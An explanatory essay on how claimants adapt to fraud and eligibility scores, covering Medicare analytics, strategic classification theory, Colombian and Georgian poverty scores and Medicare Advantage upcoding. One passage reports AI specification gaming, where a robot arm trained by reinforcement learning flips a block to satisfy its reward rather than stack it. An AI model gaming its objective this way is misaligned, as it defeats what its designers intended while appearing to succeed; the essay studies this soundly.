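# How Claimants Adapt to Automated Fraud Detection, and What It Shows About Specification Gaming

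## Fraud scores, claimants who respond, and specification gaming

Automated fraud detection uses written rules or statistical models to pick out claims that deserve a closer look. Insurers use it on medical and accident claims, tax offices on returns, and benefit agencies on applications for support. A claimant here is anyone who reports information to obtain a payment or a lower tax bill, such as a household, a firm, a medical practice, or an insurer that bills the state.

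Most of these systems produce a fraud score, a number used to rank claims or claimants for checking, holding or refusal. Because fraud can't be observed directly, the systems calculate the score from proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about, such as how many bills a clinic sends in a week. Claimants learn which quantities count from refusals, rumours or published rules, and some change what they report. Gaming, which may be legal or fraudulent, means changing a measured quantity without changing the fact it stands for.

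Researchers in artificial intelligence use the related term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the objective a designer wrote down but not the one the designer intended. Writers on both subjects cite Goodhart's law to explain the problem. It is less clear how much the human cases can teach about the AI ones, partly because claimants, unlike a program in training, have bank balances, advisers and a fear of prosecution.

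### From claim to flag to training data

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays more than a billion claims a year, and staff generally read the medical records behind fewer than one in a hundred. The report *Medicare* (2026) is the current official account of how the programme chooses which records to read. It was published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

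Simple rules, which use no AI, first deny claims with missing data or claims for two services that nobody should bill together. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, then runs a set of models to find odd billing, such as a sudden jump in one service, a provider who bills far more than its peers, or more than 24 hours of care in one day. Some of these models use machine learning. The models give each provider a risk score, and a high score becomes a lead. Contractors sort the leads, open a case where they suspect fraud, and then interview patients, visit premises and read records. CMS can suspend payments during the investigation and later remove the provider from the programme.

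The models mostly score providers, not single claims, and CMS officials told GAO that they have no authority to deny a claim on analytics alone. The scores therefore guide people, whose actions produce most of the effect. CMS estimates that its actions prevented $11.9 billion in suspect payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Automated denials aimed at particular providers account for $132 million of that, and payment suspensions and removals account for about $10.5 billion. The $10.5 billion is a projection of avoided costs, so it is less certain than a direct count.

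The last step is feedback, in which CMS records which model produced each lead and what action followed, then uses the record to update or retire models. It has not always done this well. In an earlier audit, *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures*, the HHS Office of Inspector General urged the agency to make better use of performance results when refining its models.

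Research on stolen payment cards describes retraining more clearly, though there the thief adapts and the customer is the victim. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the daily routine of a system like the one their industrial partner runs. Hand-written rules block the most obviously suspicious transactions. A statistical model scores the rest, and investigators telephone the cardholders behind the few highest-ranked alerts. Each call yields a label, genuine or fraudulent, and the company usually retrains the model at the end of the day. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, perhaps a month, the company labels it genuine and trains on that too.

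Under this default, a fraud that gets past both the model and the cardholder enters the training data as honest behaviour, so one successful evasion makes the next model more likely to pass similar cases. Investigators label only transactions that already looked suspicious, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Cardholders have a reason to read their statements and complain, but when someone understates income to a benefit office, there is often no one with a similar reason to notice and report it.

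Contractors told GAO that fraudsters switch to other services once investigators catch on to a scheme, and that a scheme stopped in one region may turn up in another. They also described a growing number of "bust-out" schemes, in which a provider bills enormous sums very quickly and hopes to collect before anyone acts. In one case from 2023 and 2024, 15 providers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS says its suspensions stopped over 99% of the payments. Starting in 2023, CMS and some contractors responded to bust-outs by running their analysis earlier, before payment. The contractors' accounts are impressions from their work, so they are good evidence that fraudsters adapt but weak evidence of how much.

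### Rare fraud and many false alarms

Adaptation by fraudsters also has consequences for people who never cheat. To see why, it helps to work through some invented numbers.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so only about 14% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The flagged honest claims are called false positives. They outnumber the detected frauds because the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims, is only 1%, so the 5% error rate applies to 99 times as many claims as the 80% detection rate.

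Now suppose half of the 800 learn to pass. The detector still flags 4,950 honest claims, since honest claimants have changed nothing, but it catches only 400 frauds, so the share of correct flags drops to 7.5%. Suppose also that the agency can get back to catching 800 only by flagging claims at a lower level of suspicion, which raises the share of honest claims flagged to 10%.

| Situation | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
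|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Half of the 800 learn to pass | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% |
| Agency flags more widely to catch 800 again | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |

The agency has recovered 400 frauds and put 4,950 more honest claimants under suspicion, a little over twelve for each fraud. None of those claimants had changed their behavior. The harm to them depends on what a flag triggers, which could be a nuisance such as a phone call or a frozen payment that can leave rent unpaid.

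The burden also falls on investigators. An office with time to check 1,000 randomly chosen flags would find about 139 frauds at the start and about 75 in either later situation. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators who see too many false alarms may begin to ignore alerts, in which case they would catch even fewer frauds than the table implies.

Deterrence could also produce the 7.5% figure. If half of the 1,000 fraudsters had been too frightened to claim, the detector would catch 400 of the remaining 500, alongside the same 4,950 false positives, and the share of correct flags would again be 7.5%. An agency that sees this share fall therefore cannot tell from it alone whether its system is failing because fraudsters evade it or working because it deters them.

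### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

A detector that becomes less effective as people adapt to it is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that governments tend to destroy a statistical pattern when they base policy on it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, restate the original version, that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

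That slogan covers several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. In the regressional kind, anyone who selects for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The highest fraud scores therefore include some people whose circumstances are merely unusual, even if nobody has tried to fool the system. In the extremal kind, a relationship that held for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. In the causal kind, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises test marks by rewriting them. In the adversarial kind, somebody with different goals acts on the measure. Claimants who game a score fall into this last kind, though Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four often occur together.

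In their account, how badly a measure fails depends on how much power someone applies to raising it. This can be called optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and for how long something is pushed toward a higher measured score. A firm that employs people to study the rule exerts much more of it than a single household that rounds its income down.

In AI the pressure comes from training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases from AI systems. In one of the simplest, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and the ones that earn reward become more frequent. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking raises that face, but turning the block upside down also raises it and is much easier. The arm learned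 to flip the block, which met the stated objective exactly. When the objective is a training reward, as here, researchers also call the behaviour reward hacking.

The obvious fix is to describe the task more fully. The reward could also require that the block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily overlook one of these conditions. They add that a better learning algorithm makes the oversight more harmful, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

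They also include people, and their first everyday example is a student who copies homework to get the right answers. The parallel with a claimant partly holds. Both cases have a stated test, an intended result and an easier way to pass the test without producing that result. But unlike a claimant, the robot arm did not read the rule, weigh the consequences of lying and decide whether to lie. A theory of claimants has to include that decision, and one that does has existed since the 2010s.

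### A game with two moves

Children who grow up with many books at home tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents who knew this could fill the attic with books nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with this example and models it as a game. Strategic classification is now the name for the wider theory of classifiers whose subjects see or guess the rule and change their features in response.

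The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which accepts or rejects. Contestant has true features *x*, sees the rule, and may present altered features Δ(*x*) instead. This has a manipulation cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)), which is the money, effort or risk of penalty involved in shifting the measured features. Contestant chooses Δ(*x*) to maximize *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Jury wants *f*(Δ(*x*)), the decision on the altered features, to match the right answer for the original ones. Since Jury has to commit before Contestant moves (economists call this a Stackelberg game), it should choose its rule by working out how Contestant will respond to each possible one.

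Suppose an agency pays 10 to everyone who scores 50 or more, and 50 is the right cutoff. Each point costs 1 to fake. Someone at 45 can reach the cutoff for 5 and come out 5 ahead. Someone at 35 would have to spend 15, so they don't try. Everyone above 40 therefore passes. Someone at exactly 40 would break even by faking the points, so they pass only if they choose to do it.

The agency can anticipate this and set the cutoff at 60. Then only people who start at 50 or above, who are the eligible ones, find it worthwhile to raise their scores to the cutoff, so the decisions are correct again. In general, if the payment is worth *V* and each point costs *k*, people will raise their scores by up to *V*/*k* points, and the agency can restore correct decisions by raising the cutoff by *V*/*k*.

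Real scores combine many features, and how hard it is to find a good scoring rule depends heavily on the costs of changing those features. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if costs are "separable", meaning roughly that each position can be given a number and the cost of a move is the difference between two numbers. The books example has costs of this kind. For general costs, even getting near the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. They also tried the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that reflected what spammers lose by changing a message, such as by removing the link they want to spread. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they had the costs somewhat wrong and there was only a little gaming. The spam was real, but the gaming followed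 a model, so the experiment is better evidence for the mathematics than for how spammers would respond.

Hennessy and Goodhart model a score that adds up weighted features, each of which people can alter at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Everyone then shifts a feature by its weight divided by its cost parameter. If that parameter is 1, a feature of weight 1 moves by 1 and raises the score by 1, while a feature of weight 2 moves by 2 and raises the score by 4. Doubling a weight therefore quadruples the distortion. The features a statistician finds most informative in old data are the ones people will alter most. In this model the statistician can cancel the distortion by subtracting the expected inflation from everybody's score, but people keep manipulating, at a cost to themselves and with no benefit to anyone, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind.

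These models make strong assumptions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that people seldom have full information about the rule they face, although most of the theory assumes they do. Knowledge of a rule usually spreads over time. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. A designer who set the cutoff at 60 on the first day, before anyone had learned to fake points, would refuse every eligible person who scored below 60.

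### What the higher cutoff costs eligible people

Even when everyone understands the rule, the cutoff of 60 burdens eligible people in a way the accuracy figure doesn't measure. Under the old cutoff, ineligible people scoring between 40 and 50 spent money on faking, and eligible people spent nothing. Under the new one, the ineligible give up, but eligible people scoring between 50 and 60 have to spend money or time on points they should not need. Someone at 52 spends 8 to receive 10. This may involve no lying, since the spending can be an adviser's fee or days collecting certificates.

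*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average minimum cost that deserving people must incur to be accepted. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution facing gaming cannot become more accurate than it would be with the ordinary cutoff without also raising the social burden. The trade may still be worthwhile, but deserving people bear the added burden, not the institution.

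Milli and colleagues recommend considering cutoffs between the two extremes, and the example shows why these can be attractive. Suppose eligible people's scores are spread evenly between 50 and 100. At a cutoff of 60, one eligible person in five has to raise their score, by 5 points on average, so the burden is 1 point per eligible person. At 55, only one in ten has to, by 2.5 points on average, so the burden is 0.25. The agency still makes wrong payments to people who score between 45 and 50, but this is about half as many as at a cutoff of 50 if those scores are also evenly spread, and the burden is a quarter of what it is at 60. They favour such a middle course for disaster relief, where the people who deserve help are in trouble and least able to prove it.

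Costs also differ between people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models this with two groups, one of which has better access to resources that raise an exam score without making a candidate better prepared for college. In the running example, suppose each point costs a second group 2 instead of 1, so its members will climb at most 5 points for a payment worth 10. With the cutoff at 60, eligible members between 50 and 55 drop out, and those between 55 and 60 bear twice the cost of people with the same scores in the first group. A cutoff of 55 would be right for the second group but would let in ineligible people from the first who start between 45 and 50, so no single cutoff gives correct decisions for both.

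Milli and colleagues examined how this might look in real data using 301,536 US credit scores, which are used for lending rather than fraud detection. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher lending threshold put more of the extra burden on Black borrowers. The gap in burden widened as the threshold rose. The scores and repayments are real, but the cost of raising a score by one point is assumed. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect and provides little evidence of its size in dollars.

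### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Claimants can also respond to a score by making real improvements. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt to raise a credit score also becomes a safer borrower. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement causally. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both.

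Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if writing such code makes people better engineers, but applicants who pile up contributions are gaming it if good engineers merely happen to write more. The hiring data may look the same in both cases, because a correlation does not show what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Using only features that cause the outcome is also not enough, and a rule that uses only a symptom can still produce improvement if changing the cause and the symptom together takes less effort than faking the symptom alone.

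A stricter cutoff might therefore do some good. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate their score, improve or do nothing. Improving is harder than manipulating but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold, which some people who would have faked a small gain can reach only by improving. The paper also finds that rules meant to equalise outcomes between groups can weaken this incentive for the disadvantaged group if the firm ignores strategic behaviour. These results are theoretical, with simulations that draw on credit-score statistics.

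The distinction between gaming and improvement applies more easily to hiring and lending than to benefits. In a means-tested programme the underlying fact is need, and claimants "improve" their claims by becoming poorer. A parent who cuts working hours to stay below an income limit has changed the underlying fact, so this is not gaming in the sense used here, although the agency may object to it as much as to a false statement.

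Whether a response is legal is a separate question from whether it changes the fact or only the measure. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for conduct that is "not dishonest or against the rules", such as buying books that go unread. In broader usage, the word also covers a clinic that invents a patient record. Both change the measure without changing the fact, but buying the books is legal, while US law, for example, forbids knowingly presenting a false claim for federal payment. Miller and colleagues observe that the word "gaming" usually carries a moral judgement, typically that of whoever operates the system.

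The legal line matters to a designer because it determines which remedies are available. Audits and penalties make lying riskier, but they do little to deter someone who has found a truthful and lawful way to score better. An agency can respond to that person only by changing what it measures or how much weight it gives each measure.

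## Colombia's poverty score after officials learned the formula

In 1994, Colombian municipalities began sending interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods to find out who should get help from the state. The system, called SISBEN, scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Its first version, SISBEN I, ran until 2003. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 a low score could also qualify them for other programmes, such as housing improvements and food for the elderly.

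SISBEN is a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from things an interviewer can see or ask about instead of checking income directly. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million urban records, covering roughly 40% of Colombia's population. The formula, printed in their later appendix, adds up points for about 24 answers. For example, a floor of tiles, vinyl or brick earns 5.9 points, while a dirt floor earns none. Declared income can contribute at most 13.7 of the 100 points, and the rest come from answers about things such as schooling, housing and plumbing.

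Colombia's poverty score was a fixed formula with no AI in it, and it was used to decide eligibility, not to detect fraud. It still probably provides the clearest record of a score being gamed. When someone fools a fraud detector, the false claim is usually recorded as honest. In Colombia, researchers have the scores and the answers behind them, a single cutoff, and an approximate date when officials got the formula. They also have separate surveys of people who had nothing to gain by lying.

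### A break at 47

At first, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify. The central government let each municipality choose when to hold interviews, and between 1994 and 1997 the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. It also isn't gaming in the sense used here, because holding an interview before an election doesn't falsify the information collected.

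Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it. Economists call a pile-up on the favourable side of a cutoff "bunching". Bunching suggests gaming because living conditions vary gradually across a population, so about as many families should score slightly above a cutoff as slightly below it. The table shows Camacho and Conover's estimate of the drop at 47 for each year's interviews.

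| Year | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at 47 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The first four estimates are too small to distinguish from zero. The break then appears within a year and keeps growing until 2001. This would fit a trick spreading from one town hall to the next, but the yearly figures can't show how it spread.

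### False answers and correct arithmetic

An official who wanted to lower a score could overwrite the result or change the answers behind it. To find out which had happened, Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the formula again. The housing and utilities parts of the score matched for more than 99% of households, and the education part for 97.5%. The demographic part matched for 89%, and most of those mismatches seem to come from the minimum wage figure, which local staff had to type into the program.

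The number of families drops at a score of 47 in both the recorded and the recalculated scores. In most cases, then, scores were lowered through false answers, from which the official program calculated a correct total. Checking only the arithmetic would have missed nearly all of these cases. The manipulation was cruder in a few municipalities. Four had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the cutoff, and eight accounted for most of the roughly 14,000 families with a score of zero, which was almost impossible to get.

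Camacho and Conover also looked for copied answers. They searched for families whose four part-scores exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month, and flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This picked out about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with about 50% of people in a 1993 national household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk handled all the interviews.

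Some of the 415,000 may be honest, since poor neighbours often live alike. The fact that 91% of them had their interviews after 1997 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because that period covers more than half of the census. But similar living conditions can't explain 45,000 identical scores in a day, and a family lying on its own could hardly have arranged them, which points to someone with control over the records.

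It's harder to say who altered the rest. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that three million people had their scores changed, about seven times the number flagged. They mention stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview, and they don't rule out lying by households or interviewers. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. Not all of this was necessarily waste, because if the formula wrongly excluded people in real need, some of the false scores may have gotten them benefits they should have had.

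### Other ways to get a break

A formula can by itself make some scores unusually common, if many combinations of answers add up to the same total. Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations and found no jump at a score of 47.

Colombia's economy also shrank by 4.2% in 1999, and the recession could have lowered scores by making more people poor. To test this explanation, the researchers used household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 to calculate what each respondent's SISBEN score would have been. The 1993 survey is especially useful because officials had used it as a pilot for SISBEN, with almost identical wording, when the answers didn't determine anyone's benefits. None of the three surveys shows a break at the cutoff of 47. In 2003, the number of people at each score drops sharply at the cutoff in the SISBEN data but not in the survey.

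The surveys sample the whole country but are much smaller than the census, with between 9,000 and 20,000 urban households each. Municipalities chose whom to interview for the census and when, and officials might simply have become better at finding poor families. Camacho and Conover checked whether interviews had shifted towards poorer municipalities or neighbourhoods but found little sign of it. Even a large shift of that kind would move the whole distribution towards lower scores rather than create a sharp drop at exactly 47.

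### Elections and the cost of cheating

In the theory of strategic classification, the person who pays to alter a feature is also the one who benefits. If Colombian officials altered the answers, they took the risk and somebody else got the insurance. Camacho and Conover suggest that the officials' reward was votes. Their model has an incumbent who can hold many interviews before an election, lower the scores of people above the cutoff, or do some of each. The share *p* of people above the cutoff whose scores the incumbent lowers is

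*p* = ψφ*Rb*(1 − *F*) / *c*

Here *R* is the value of winning to the incumbent, *b* is the value of eligibility to a voter, ψ is how competitive the election is, φ is how readily voters respond to a benefit, and *F* is the share of people already below the cutoff. The cost of cheating, including the risk of being caught, is *c*, and halving it doubles the cheating. A similar expression, with its own cost, gives the share of interviews held before the election. Learning the formula lowers an official's cost of cheating but not the cost of interviewing, so the model predicts a move from extra interviews to false scores, which is the sequence the records show.

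The model also predicts more cheating where elections are close. Camacho and Conover measured competition by the winner's margin in the previous mayoral election. In interviews from the six months before the vote, a one-standard-deviation rise in competition went with a break at 47 that was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. The relationship disappears in interviews from the preceding six months, which they used as a check. A second check, using the same months one year earlier, is weaker. Its estimate is 0.07, but it is uncertain enough that the true effect might be at least as large as in the election year. The main result rests on only 132 observations of municipalities in election years.

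Colombian mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, which seems to weaken the motive, but they could still help their party's candidate or run for another post later.

The evidence on local monitoring is thin. In the appendix to the published article, Camacho and Conover report that municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers had smaller breaks. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with a break 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations smaller, depending on the measure. This is consistent with the idea that scrutiny deters cheating, but towns with many newspaper readers also differ from other towns in many other ways, and the circulation figures date from 2004, after SISBEN I had ended.

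### Georgian households that asked for a second interview

Georgia, in the Caucasus, has a similar system called Targeted Social Assistance, but there households seem to have done the gaming. The programme began in 2006 and has used its current type of formula since 2015. The score divides a household's estimated consumption by its estimated needs, which depend on its members' ages and health (Diakonidze 2023, *Targeted Social Assistance in Georgia*). Lower scores bring higher payments.

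The payments fall in steps. In 2019, a household just below 65,000 points received 30 lari per person per month, and a household just above received nothing except a child benefit. For a family of four, that step was worth 120 lari a month. Poor families near the cutoff had an average income of about 288 lari, or 100 US dollars. Two lower steps, at 57,000 and 60,000 points, were worth only 10 lari per person.

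*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) uses the agency's records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019. The distribution of scores from first interviews is smooth at all three steps. Households' latest scores, which include any reassessments, bunch just below 65,000 and nowhere else. A household that disagrees with its score can ask for a new interview after a year. About 10% of households just below 65,000 did so, compared with about 30% just above it. The share of households reassessed on the agency's initiative, for instance after a birth or a death in the family, does not jump at 65,000.

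McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat the request as a gamble. A household asks for a new interview if

*p*(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *C*

where *p* is now the chance that the new score brings a higher payment, *q* the chance that the agency judges the household's information unreliable, *G* the gain from a higher payment, *L* the loss from a penalty and *C* the trouble of another interview. The penalty is severe, since the agency stops all payments for at least a year. At 65,000 the possible gain *G* jumps, while *p* and *q* do not, so requests should jump there too.

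But the same formula also describes an honest household that thinks the interviewer made a mistake, because that household too has more reason to complain when 120 lari depend on the answer. Some of the bunching may therefore come from genuine corrections, which people seek mostly when a correction would bring them money.

To look more directly for gaming, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared how each answer changed between interviews. Households that had asked for the new interview were more likely than households the agency had chosen to revisit to report a drop in farm assets, especially livestock. Land and house quality, which are hard to hide, showed no such difference. The data can't separate families who moved their animals to a neighbour's field for the day from families who sold them, which would not be gaming.

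The households that responded to the cutoff were mostly rural and poorer than others with similar scores. They were 24% more likely than average to own livestock and 20% less likely to be in the top third by income. About 12% of households just above 65,000 managed to move below it, and two other estimates give 11% and 13%. Extra payments and visits cost about 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what the state had initially paid to households scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. Those initial payments were much smaller than the programme's whole budget.

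The bunching result has held up better than the findings about what happened to these families afterwards. In a 2022 draft, McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that men in households that tried to lower their scores later worked more. The 2024 version, which uses a different method, finds the effect among women instead.

Two studies also link the Georgian programme to elections. *How Social Assistance Shapes Election Outcomes* (Papava and Katsadze, 2025) found that the governing party's vote share in 2024 was higher where the number of recipients had grown more. The Social Justice Center's *Targeted Social Assistance Program in Georgia and Its Link to Electoral Outcomes* reports larger shares of recipients in election years between 2012 and 2021. A government can expand a programme before an election without falsifying scores, so neither pattern is evidence of gaming by officials.

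### Changing what the formula counts

Georgia had tried to make its score harder to game before any of these interviews took place. Under the earlier formula, officials believed that families were hiding household goods from the interviewer. *Continuous Improvement* (Baum, Mshvidobadze and Posadas, 2016) describes a government review that began in 2013 and examined goods that families could hide and the subjective judgements of the agency's staff. According to the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, the review aimed to drop goods that were easy to hide and add items that were easy to verify.

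The new formula left out household appliances and, Diakonidze reports, gave more weight to spending on utilities. Leaving out appliances also helped some honest families, whose broken old appliances had counted against them as if they worked. The government tested the formula with households in the spring of 2015, and *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* reports that the test confirmed predictions about who would gain and lose. The test was too short to show much about how people would respond once they knew the new rule. The livestock in McConnell and Millán-Quijano's data disappeared while this revised formula was in use.

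Later work dealt as much with ordinary error as with gaming. The World Bank's *Assessing the Targeting System in Georgia* (2020) found that the agency was entering current prices into a formula estimated at 2013 prices, so inflation made families look better off even when their circumstances hadn't changed. The paper proposed a new formula, which in its simulations raised coverage of the poorest tenth of the population from 69% to 77%. The new formula left out some kinds of utility spending because surveys measure them unreliably, although utility bills had been given more weight in 2015 to make up for the loss of appliances as indicators. A proxy that is hard to hide can therefore still be a poor guide to need.

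Honorati, Carraro and Sormani (*From Pilot to Policy*, 2026) estimated the formula again from recent survey data, helped the government run a pilot and used its results to propose final adjustments. They also discuss moving towards a means test, which would rely more on income itself.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano instead propose changing the payments, replacing the large step at 65,000 with several small ones or a smooth decline. Crossing any one line would then be worth less, so fewer people would take the risk. Honest families would also lose less when an interviewer's mistake made their score slightly too high. However, hiding a cow would still bring in a little more money at every score, and without the large step the gaming would no longer show up as bunching, so researchers would find it harder to detect.

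### What disclosure caused

The published version of the Colombian study, Camacho and Conover (2011), states only that the break at 47 "coincided with the release of the score algorithm to local officials". The evidence for a causal link is still strong. Four years of interviews show no break, and then one appears in the first full year after the release. The break is exactly at the cutoff, and officials who knew the weights could easily work out a set of answers that would pass and reuse it.

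But every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time, so there is no group of uninformed towns to compare with. The public was also learning during these years that an interview alone was not enough and that a family needed a low score, which would have increased the demand for false scores even if the formula had stayed secret. Local offices also already had the program that calculated the scores, so a patient clerk could presumably have found passing answers by trial and error. In that case, the pamphlet made cheating easier and quicker but was not strictly necessary.

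The Colombian government wrote a new questionnaire for the second version of SISBEN, which started in 2003. It also kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. These changes came together, so the effect of secrecy can't be isolated. Families can guess that a refrigerator makes them look richer without knowing the exact weights, and secrecy did not stop gaming altogether. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals under the second version.

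The Georgian households didn't need the formula. A family that has just lost its payment knows that it scored too high and can guess that owning fewer animals would help. The formula was much more useful to Colombian officials who wanted thousands of files to pass at the first attempt. Withholding it would therefore probably hinder organised cheating more than a single family's small lie. An experiment, such as the later one in Kenya, could measure how much harm disclosure does, but whether a government may keep such a formula secret is partly for the courts to decide.

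## Diagnosis codes and payments in US Medicare Advantage

In Colombia and Georgia, gaming worked only if it moved a family across a cutoff. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, has no such cutoff, and an extra diagnosis can bring in money for almost any patient. The claimants are insurers, which report their members' illnesses to the government and receive more money for members who appear sicker. The payment formula is a published regression that doesn't use AI, and it is designed to set a price, not to detect fraud.

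*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), puts this year's payments to the private plans at $615 billion. MedPAC is an independent agency that advises Congress. In 2025 the plans covered 34.9 million people, or 55% of those who could join one.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed amount for each member and has to cover the member's care. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones, for instance by designing benefits unattractive to sick people. Risk adjustment, which Medicare phased in between 2004 and 2007, pays more for people with higher expected costs, so that a member with heart failure should be no less profitable than a healthy one.

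Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, describe how a visit to the doctor turns into a payment. The doctor takes notes, and billing staff turn them into a claim with diagnosis codes. The insurer collects a year's codes and sends them to CMS. CMS sorts the codes into groups of related conditions, each with its own weight. The weights for a member's conditions, age and sex add up to a risk score *r*, and the next year's payment is

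*S* = *C* × *r*

where *C* is a base amount for the county. CMS gets the weights from a regression of spending on conditions among patients in traditional Medicare, whose average score is 1.0.

In MedPAC's example for 2022, Medicare paid an insurer $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for the diabetes. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, the payment rose by $3,620 to $11,630. Across the 20 most common condition groups, reporting one more raises the annual payment by about $3,400 on average.

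The regression can make Medicare overpay even when every diagnosis is true. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to record every illness, because most of their pay depends on procedures. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 have diabetes, and that a person costs $11,000 a year with diabetes and $8,000 without it. If doctors record only ten of the 20 cases, the regression gives a cost of $11,000 for those ten people and about $8,333 for each of the other 90, because ten of them also have diabetes. An insurer that enrols the same 100 people and records all 20 cases then receives about $887,000 for patients who cost $860,000, an overpayment of 3%.

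Extra diagnoses also help an insurer compete. Each insurer bids a price for covering its members. If the bid is below a benchmark multiplied by the members' average risk score, the insurer keeps part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mainly on extra benefits. MedPAC compares three hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. A plan with an average score of 0.97 gets a rebate of $15 per member per month, while a plan that records more diagnoses and scores 1.03 gets $52. A plan with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating gets $49, still less than the plan that records more diagnoses. This resembles Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which anyone who stops manipulating while others continue falls behind.

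### How insurers find more diagnoses

Insurers look for conditions that doctors' claims have left out. In a chart review, staff or software search a patient's medical records for illnesses the insurer can add. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks about the patient's health, sometimes at the patient's home. Some insurers send doctors a list of suspected diagnoses and pay them for each completed form or each code. MedPAC found 9.0 million condition groups in the 2022 data that came only from chart reviews, and 5.7 million that came only from health risk assessments. Together, the two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare.

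Risk scores can also depend on who owns a medical practice. MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues that followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. They did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. Both would probably have risen if the patients had become that much sicker.

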